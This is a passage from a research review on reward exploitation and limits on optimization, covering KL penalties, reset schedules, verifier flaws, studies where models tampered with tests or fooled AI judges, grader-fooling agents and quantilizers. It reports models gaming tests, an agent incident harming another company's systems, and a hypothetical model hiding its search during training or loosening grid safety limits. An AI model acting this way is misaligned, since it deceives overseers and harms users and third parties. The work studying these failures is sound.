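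The table applies this to the earlier example with ordinary answers, good answers and a one-in-a-million exploit worth −100, using τ = 2 in every round.

| Round | Distance from the latest reference (nats) | Distance from the starting policy (nats) | Exploit | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008% | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.7% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 35% | −34 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 97.6% | −97.5 |

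No round moves the policy much more than 1 nat from that round's reference, but after four rounds the policy exploits the proxy almost every time. If the reference had not been reset between rounds, the same penalty would have kept the exploit rate at 0.008%.

This calculation assumes that each round reaches its best policy, and real runs can turn out better. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarize Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a gold model. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two other models improved, and the fourth stayed at about 82%.

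In theory, a single run with a weaker penalty should have given the same policy as the resets, but it reached a lower true reward at a similar proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues think long rounds let training settle in regions where the reward changes slowly and the proxy is more accurate. If so, the benefit comes from the path training takes, since the penalty no longer restricts where it can end up.

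### How far training moves without a penalty

Reinforcement learning can keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some runs used reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, while others trained the model to imitate supplied answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had moved less and lost less of their ability on other tasks.

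They then compared four training methods on the science questions. The two in which the model learned from its own answers moved it much less than the two that used answers from elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning moved models less, though distance predicted lost abilities only moderately well (correlation 0.52).

A model can learn to solve a problem every time without moving far from its starting policy. If it initially solves the problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the closest policy that always solves it keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, and is ln(1/p) nats away. That distance is 2.3 nats for an initial success rate of 10%, and 6.9 nats for one success in a thousand. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest policy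 that always earns the reward.

If real training did this, exploits and correct answers would keep their original ratio, so rare exploits would stay rare on any problem the model could already solve reasonably often. But some of Khalifa and colleagues' models almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began and later abandoned correct solutions for cheating. One cheated on 96% of problems in the final evaluation.

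One reason for the difference is that an exploit learned on a hard problem can spread to an easy one, because the model uses the same weights for both. As evidence, *Wrong the Same Way* reports that exploitation increased as the same exploit worked on more prompts, and that this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

The distance that Shenfeld and colleagues mainly use also changes little when a model learns a new exploit. It averages over what the starting policy would write, whereas the KL penalty averages over what the trained policy writes. If an exploit's probability rises from one in a million to 38%, the KL penalty's measure rises by 4.6 nats but their distance rises by only 0.5. A model could look close to its starting policy while exploiting its reward in more than a third of its answers. Shenfeld and colleagues' largest model had 7 billion parameters,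 and they don't know whether the link between distance and lost abilities holds for the largest models.

### When a program checks the answer

A program that checks a final answer against a known one avoids most of a reward model's errors. *DAPO* rewrote its mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a simple rule can grade reliably. A pass-or-fail score also has a maximum, so it can't have the heavy-tailed errors that make a KL penalty useless. With an accurate check, a model can move far from its starting point and still improve at the real task, as *DAPO*'s model did on competition problems.

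Checks on code are easier to fool. Unit tests compare a program's outputs with the expected ones, but only for some inputs, and a model may be able to edit the tests. A solution that fools the tests gets the same full reward as a correct one.

This changes the argument about argmax selection, which needs a bad option that outscores every good one. Under a pass-or-fail check, an exploit can only tie with a correct solution, so exploits have the advantage where the model can't find correct solutions. For small steps, the update pushes an accepted answer up in proportion to the gap between its score and the model's average score on that problem. If the model passes 90% of the time, the gap is 0.1. If it passes 10% of the time, the gap is 0.9, and an equally rare exploit initially grows nine times as fast.

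When an exploit spreads on a hard problem, the score rises just as it would if the model were learning to solve the problem, so developers need a second, better check to tell the difference. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses rules that allow or block actions, such as access to cloud services, because a program can grade decisions under these rules exactly. The experiment compared training on the exact reward with training on several deliberately damaged versions of the check. Training on one of the damaged versions lowered true reward in every replication run, and significantly in most.

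### Exploitation during training

Few studies of reward exploitation vary how tightly training holds a model to its starting policy. Ackermann and colleagues did so by training Qwen models on school mathematics with and without a KL penalty. The final answer was graded by a rule in some runs and by a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, given the correct answer, in others. The table shows the models' accuracy on test problems.

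| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty held back the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its accuracy without the penalty and gained 18 percentage points with it. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The figures for the larger model come from single runs, but a difference of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance. These results support dropping the penalty only when the check is accurate.

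Longer training also slightly reduced accuracy on the hardest questions under a rule-based reward. On a harder set of mathematics problems, without a penalty, accuracy on those questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest questions rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Training had apparently concentrated on questions where the reward was easy to get.

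A KL penalty may do little if the proxy has almost nothing to do with the goal. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions with a τ of 0.02. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. Over 476 steps, the proxy reward rose steadily while the true reward stayed near zero. Training lowered accuracy on separate test questions from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The model had learned to fill its limit of 256 tokens, which often left no room for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk chose a bad proxy on purpose. They didn't vary the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger one would have helped.

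Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied how quickly exploitation becomes common. They ran reinforcement learning 325 times on programming problems with a deliberate loophole, using Qwen models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the loophole let the model earn full reward by writing its own test function and passing it. They counted exploitation as starting at the first training step where at least half of the model's answers used the loophole.

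Exploitation tended to start earlier when the model wrote more answers per problem, because a rare exploit had more chances to appear. It also started earlier when easy problems came before hard ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order saves for last the problems where correct solutions are too rare to compete with exploits, which is what the nine-to-one calculation would predict. They built a simulator of the training process to choose better orders. Exploitation started 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the models wrote slightly more correct code before it began.

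Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also seems to have helped. In one setting, Deng and colleagues cut it to less than half its usual value, and few if any of the ten runs appear to have reached onset before training ended. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training did not always reach onset sooner, and runs with identical settings gave quite different results. When Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median onset of five others with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. Their comparisons concern the speed and content of training, so they don't show how far from the starting policy exploitation takes over.

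Khalifa and colleagues varied the starting policy instead. Before reinforcement learning, they trained three small models on 2,000 example solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. In all three models, cheating rose sharply latest with the 5% mixture. With that mixture, one Qwen model leveled off at a cheating rate of about 19%, compared with 45–52% for the other mixtures. A Llama model ended at about 80% with every mixture, so starting with fewer cheats only delayed its cheating.

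All these researchers built the loopholes or flawed proxies themselves, but companies have met the same problem in their own training. Khalifa and colleagues note that a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic documented similar tampering with tests in production training environments. *Wrong the Same Way* cites that study for the more worrying finding that models which learned to cheat there went on to misbehave more broadly. That finding shows why exploitation matters, but not how it depends on how far training moves a model. Deng and colleagues also cite an August 2026 Anthropic post in connection with reports that new exploits and loopholes were outpacing efforts to filter or fix them.

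### Exploitation by finished models

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often finished models cheat. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written description. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve large software projects, when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter problems from LiveCodeBench with one wrong result. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others changed a function's output based on how many times the tests had called it, or redefined when two values count as equal.

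More capable models generally cheated more, as one might expect from the sudden changes in Pan and colleagues' larger networks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. These models differ in training as well as ability, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't measure how far any of the models moved from its starting policy.

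Zhong and colleagues also found that small changes to the instructions greatly reduced cheating. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain if a test looked wrong cut its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, giving it a way to flag the problem to a person and stop cut the rate from 54% to 9%. GPT-5 behaved more like a system with a habit of making tests pass, which clear instructions could usually override. A model that maximized its test score outright would have kept cheating despite both changes.

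### How much harm the exploits have done

These studies suggest that a model can exploit its reward without coming close to a global maximum. By the end of training, Sahoo and Shenk's model had stopped answering most questions, though its proxy reward averaged only about 1.7 out of a possible 6. Khalifa and colleagues' models picked up an exploit in about 100 steps. Small steps did not protect the true reward in these studies, and anyone who expects them to would need to explain these failures.

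However, these exploits mostly produced wrong answers, useless code and wasted training. None of these resembles the extremal argument's worst case, in which the highest-scoring plan is a disaster. The exploits were also close to ordinary behavior, since many programmers have edited tests or hard-coded answers.

Part of the explanation may be that small steps favor exploits near what a model already does, and these tend to be minor. A simpler explanation is that the models had little power to do harm, and these experiments can't separate the two. Most models wrote short answers or programs in a closed environment, where the worst they could do was fake a test result. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a sign that developers can't expect to close every loophole in advance. Those agents harmed another company's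 systems, which no model in the controlled experiments could have done.

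## Does the argument return when the trained system itself searches over plans?

A trained model can optimize too, by comparing possible plans and choosing one. Limiting how much training optimizes the model's weights need not limit how much the model optimizes its plans. For example, even if developers stop training a chess program's evaluation network early and freeze its weights, a user with a faster computer can still make the program examine a thousand times as many lines of play. That usually improves its chess, but it also gives the program more chances to find a position that the network wrongly rates as winning.

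If a KL limit keeps a model's outputs close to those of the starting policy, the earlier bounds hold no matter how much the model searches internally. But they hold only for the kinds of prompts on which developers measured the distance, and only until someone adds more search on top of the model. Suppose a trained model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a plan that it would greatly overrate. A developer then has it write a million plans and carry out the one it rates highest. If no other plan is rated higher than the overrated one, the system chooses the overrated plan 63% of the time. The KL divergence between the system's choices and the trained model's own outputs can reach 12.8 nats, even though the weights haven't changed.

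### An agent that wants high grades

One way to build a planning system is to have an actor propose plans and a grader score them. Developers who want diamonds, for example, might use a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, and train the actor to propose plans that score highly. If the training works exactly as intended, the actor optimizes for high predictions rather than diamonds. The best plan is then one that makes the grader return an absurdly large number, so a capable enough actor will search for plans that fool the grader.

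In one thought experiment, a mother whose son misbehaves at school could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about how highly she would rate his work and behavior. At first, the two versions of the boy act alike. As the boy who cares about her ratings gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves being near the teacher, so he does less work and spends more time at the gym. Eventually he works out that some meaningless scribbles on a blackboard, with his head tilted at the right angle, would make his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard and behaving well may develop other problems, but he has no reason to look for the scribbles, because they don't involve working hard.

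This argument is about the trained agent's goals, and it doesn't rule out using grades in training. As with the robot rewarded for binning rubbish, rewarding an agent for touching diamonds may produce an agent that pursues diamonds rather than the reward. The argument also doesn't depend on the agent tampering with equipment, since the grader could be a hypothetical judgment, such as what Einstein would think of a plan after considering it for a while.

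An agent can also grade its plans without making a high grade its goal. Suppose someone thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun because they want to have fun. If their only goal were to find the plan that sounds most fun, they would accept one that misled them into expecting fun.

Supporters of the argument extend it to a system that picks the highest-rated of all possible plans (argmax), which they say makes the optimizer's curse as strong as it can be. The number of plans alone doesn't establish this. If all plans are equally good and the rating errors are normally distributed, the highest-rated of a million plans looks only about 4.9 standard deviations better than it is. The argument holds only if some plans can mislead the grader by far more than ordinary errors, such as a plan whose description manipulates the person reading it.

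Such plans are more plausible when the agent can write three paragraphs of English than when it chooses among a few fixed actions, because it has more scope for manipulation. This applies even to simple goals such as planting flowers, because the misleading part of the plan need not involve flowers. One supporter personally estimated a probability of about 95% that nobody will train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter. A critic pointed out that the grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the particular actor it faces can't exploit its errors.

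### Agents that weigh only a few plans

The proposed alternative is an agent more like the second boy. Suppose he arrives at school and his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that he will still be thinking about it in maths class, so he finds an excuse to walk away. His desire to work hard affects which problem he notices and which plan comes to mind, but he never searches for the plan he would rate most highly.

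Supporters have sketched a program that starts with a plan to do nothing and uses its model of the world to generate five possible changes. It adopts the first change that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats this until none of the suggested changes helps. A more reflective agent could also predict the results of different ways of searching. It wouldn't search through every possible plan, because it would expect to choose one that it overrates and end up with fewer diamonds.

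If an agent thought of plans at random and one plan in a billion would fool it, considering three plans would give it a three-in-a-billion chance of meeting one that did, and considering a trillion would make this almost certain. Real agents don't think of plans at random, however. The critic replied that considering only two or three plans is not safe in itself, because safety also depends on how the agent came up with them. If training has favored a way of thinking that produces high-scoring plans, most of the selection has happened before the agent compares any plans. If that selection raises the share of misleading plans among the agent's ideas to 1%, an agent that considers three plans has about a 3% chance of meeting a misleading one.

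Small increases in probability also multiply over repeated choices. In the sketched program, choosing from five suggestions makes any particular change at most five times as likely, so over 20 rounds a particular sequence of changes can become up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, times as likely. The increases multiply in the same way when a quantilizer limits each token instead of the whole text.

Supporters answer that what an agent wants affects which plans it thinks of. Training that makes an agent want diamonds also teaches it tricks for making diamonds, while training that makes it want high grades teaches it tricks for getting high grades. An agent that wants diamonds would therefore rarely think of attacking its own judgment. This is plausible, and it is a reason to prefer such an agent. But it makes safety depend on which desires and habits training produced, and the critic had complained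 that the argument contained little about that.

The two kinds of agent are also hard to tell apart by how they work. The sketched program keeps a change only if it raises a score, and to the critic this looked like the design it was supposed to replace. Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, originally objected that any useful agent must do something equivalent to optimizing against an internal grader. After a clarification, Gillen agreed to remove the passage as a misunderstanding.

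Another commenter drew a clearer distinction between judging plans and aiming for high judgments. Almost any planner has some part that judges plans, much as people tend to do what feels like a good idea. The special danger arises when the agent's model of the world includes that part of itself and the agent's goal becomes getting a high output from it, like a hedonist who plans only to have pleasant thoughts. On this account, a planner can come to pursue high grades from its own judging part, but it doesn't have to.

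Current models may have some of both motives. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* discusses an AI that largely wants to help but does sloppy safety work because it also wants to score well, and describes this as somewhat similar to the current situation. It considers using few resources to satisfy the desire to score well, so that the AI has less reason to cheat, though the AI might then try less hard. GPT-5's behavior on impossible programming tasks is consistent with this mix of motives, since it often cheated to pass the tests but mostly stopped when it had clear permission to report the problem.

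### Imperfect values are also a proxy

Guaranteeing that an agent wants diamonds directly is no easier than guaranteeing that a grader is good. A trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for producing them, and the agent could end up making pictures. Or the trainer might reward an agent that was thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and that agent could fill the world with clear quartz. Similarly, a mother who tries to make her son value hard work might instead make him value difficulty, so that he takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

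Each of these agents pursues its actual goal, but that goal is a proxy for what its trainer wanted. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks when maximizing a proxy does harm, and gives everyday examples of proxies, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. For this question, it doesn't matter whether the proxy is a separate grader or the agent's own values.

A chosen plan can turn out badly because the agent is wrong about what the plan will do, or because the agent is right about that but wants the wrong thing. A reflective agent that wants diamonds has good reason to guard against the first mistake, since a plan that only seems to produce diamonds fails by the agent's own standards. It has no such reason to correct the second, because an agent that wants quartz regards a world full of quartz as a success. Giving an agent direct goals therefore removes one reason for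 it to search for misleading plans, but leaves the original problem of optimizing U when people want V. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, in which the optimizer drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, also applies to an agent that values U for its own sake.

Supporters reply that values don't have to be exactly right. Someone obsessed with pink diamonds and someone obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds. A person who values candy has thousands of small habits connected with it and would still value candy without a few of them. A child who likes mocha isn't looking for ways to displease a parent who prefers lattes. The critic agrees that losing a small piece of a value does little damage, but worries about training that adds a wrong piece, as when a trainer rewards pictures of diamonds. Supporters accept that an agent with bad enough values would be deadly, however it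 chose its plans.

An agent that seeks high grades arguably has two sources of error. The grades can differ from its trainer's values, and those values can differ from what is good. An agent trained to share the trainer's values has only the second if the training succeeds. The critic replied that training can fail, and that the size of the gaps matters, not their number. That seems right, and nobody has measured the gaps. The argument does show that a perfectly trained grade-seeker can still be dangerous, whereas an agent that perfectly shares good values would not be.

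### Would an agent that searches less lose?

Even if limited search is safer, agents that use it may have to compete with agents that don't. Another critic argued that in a fair contest, such as economic competition from equal starting resources, an agent that uses argmax selection, or gets as close to it as possible, would beat one that doesn't. If the critic is right, safety would require finding a way to make argmax selection safe.

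The reply was that argmax selection is a bad way to compete. An agent that examines every possible plan has to examine the ones it is most likely to overrate, and then has to spend effort protecting its judgment from what its own search finds. A sensible agent would decide which plans are worth thinking about and ignore the rest.

The critic answered that an agent still maximizes over the plans it does consider. People think selectively, yet they often fall for scams, cults and destructive ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and so might come across dangerous ideas just as often. The supporter thought most such cases involve other people deliberately crafting ideas to win converts, but accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than previously assumed.

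The reply defeats the literal version of the objection, because no real competitor could examine every plan, and an agent that did would probably fool itself. A weaker version survives, because real competitors can still choose how much to search. Extra search helps an agent when its evaluations are accurate, and markets give quick, fairly reliable feedback on profit. A firm's agent could therefore make more money by searching harder, while most of the harm fell on other people. It would win the competition even though the true reward, V, had fallen, because competition weeds out agents that misjudge how well their plans serve their goals but not agents that have the wrong goals.

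### Matching the search to the reliability of the goal

Gillen accepts that the agent will optimize an imperfect goal and proposes limiting how hard it does so. A maximizer needs a proxy that is right about every plan it might find, whereas a softer optimizer, such as a quantilizer, can work with one that is right on average about ordinary plans. Many more possible proxies meet the second standard, so it is easier for designers to find one.

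Gillen suggests deriving a quantilizer's q, the fraction of plans it keeps, from a measured limit on the proxy's average error. Selecting the top plans can multiply that error by at most 1/q. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the average error on ordinary plans is 0.01, the average error among the top 10% is at most 0.1. Among the top 1% it could be 1, the largest error possible, so the guarantee is worthless. Reducing the average error on ordinary plans to 0.001 would lower the limit for the top 1% to 0.1. The agent can therefore optimize harder as its knowledge of the goal improves.

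Gillen considers every true reward consistent with the measured error and picks the distribution over plans with the highest guaranteed average reward. This distribution is often an ordinary quantilizer. With Gillen's measure of error, it sometimes also drops the highest-scoring plans, because their true reward is too uncertain. This directly addresses extremal Goodhart, since a maximizer would choose those plans.

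Developers could measure the error by holding back some examples that people have rated, but the number they need grows quickly with the strength of the search. If a random sample of n ordinary plans contains no disasters, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Picking at random from the top fraction q of plans can raise that rate by a factor of up to 1/q, so keeping disasters below 1% after the selection takes about 300/q examples with no disasters.

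| Fraction of plans kept (q) | Clean examples needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 |
| One in a million | 300 million |

Theory can supply a limit without held-back examples, but it may be much too cautious. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error of a digit classifier whose true error was estimated at 1.8%. An agent that relied on this bound could select only about a ninth as strongly as one that knew the true error.

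These guarantees cover only the kinds of outcomes that people can rate. Gillen acknowledges this, and says a designer has to rely on prior assumptions about how similar situations entirely absent from the training data are to familiar ones. Part of the solution may be simple, since an agent could become less certain the further an outcome is from its training data. Gillen hopes that such an agent could run an experiment or solve a mathematics problem without a full account of human values.

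One commenter said that the proposal limits the damage from Goodhart's law but doesn't solve it, and that developers would always want to allow a little more optimization. Gillen replied that they might be less tempted to change q if its value came from theory. But the post also says that the limit will restrict the agent's abilities in a way that people will want to bypass. Another commenter objected that almost any way of restraining a policy, including a KL penalty, is the best response to some worst case, so being optimal in this sense is a weak reason to choose a method. Gillen answered that developers can measure the error limit this method uses instead of guessing it.

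A more practical problem is that a real planner builds a plan step by step, so small choices can add up here too. Gillen's method avoids this if each step takes proper account of the others, but Charlie Steiner doubted that plans can often be divided exactly in this way. Gillen hoped to prove that an approximate division would be enough, but hadn't yet worked on it.

The method also has to control the search that the trained model runs. Gillen describes a training objective whose ideal solution is a soft optimizer. But the trained model could search harder than it appears to, and hold back during training to satisfy the objective. Gillen lists this among the most important unsolved problems.

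### Models with frozen weights

Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. But they acknowledge that a model trained with early stopping and deployed with frozen weights isn't explicitly maximizing an objective, unlike the agent in their main theorem.

They interpret early stopping, and keeping a model close to its starting policy, as ways to limit how much the agent learns about its environment. Freezing the weights doesn't preserve that limit. A frozen model that can read files, run tests and search the web keeps learning about its environment, and can use what it learns in its next decision. It can also compare more plans if given more time. Freezing does prevent further training from reinforcing a successful exploit. But it also rules out correcting the model's values by retraining, which is close to the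 remedy that Marklund and colleagues recommend.

Suppose a frozen model maintains the software of an electricity grid. It might fix bugs in the ways that became habitual during training. Or it might predict how each possible change would affect the number of recorded outages, and loosen the safety limits because that lowers the number most. Training could have moved the weights equally far in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from that distance which kind of model was running the grid. The second model is much closer to the agent in the theorem, even though nobody is training it any more. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when frozen models are safe to future work.
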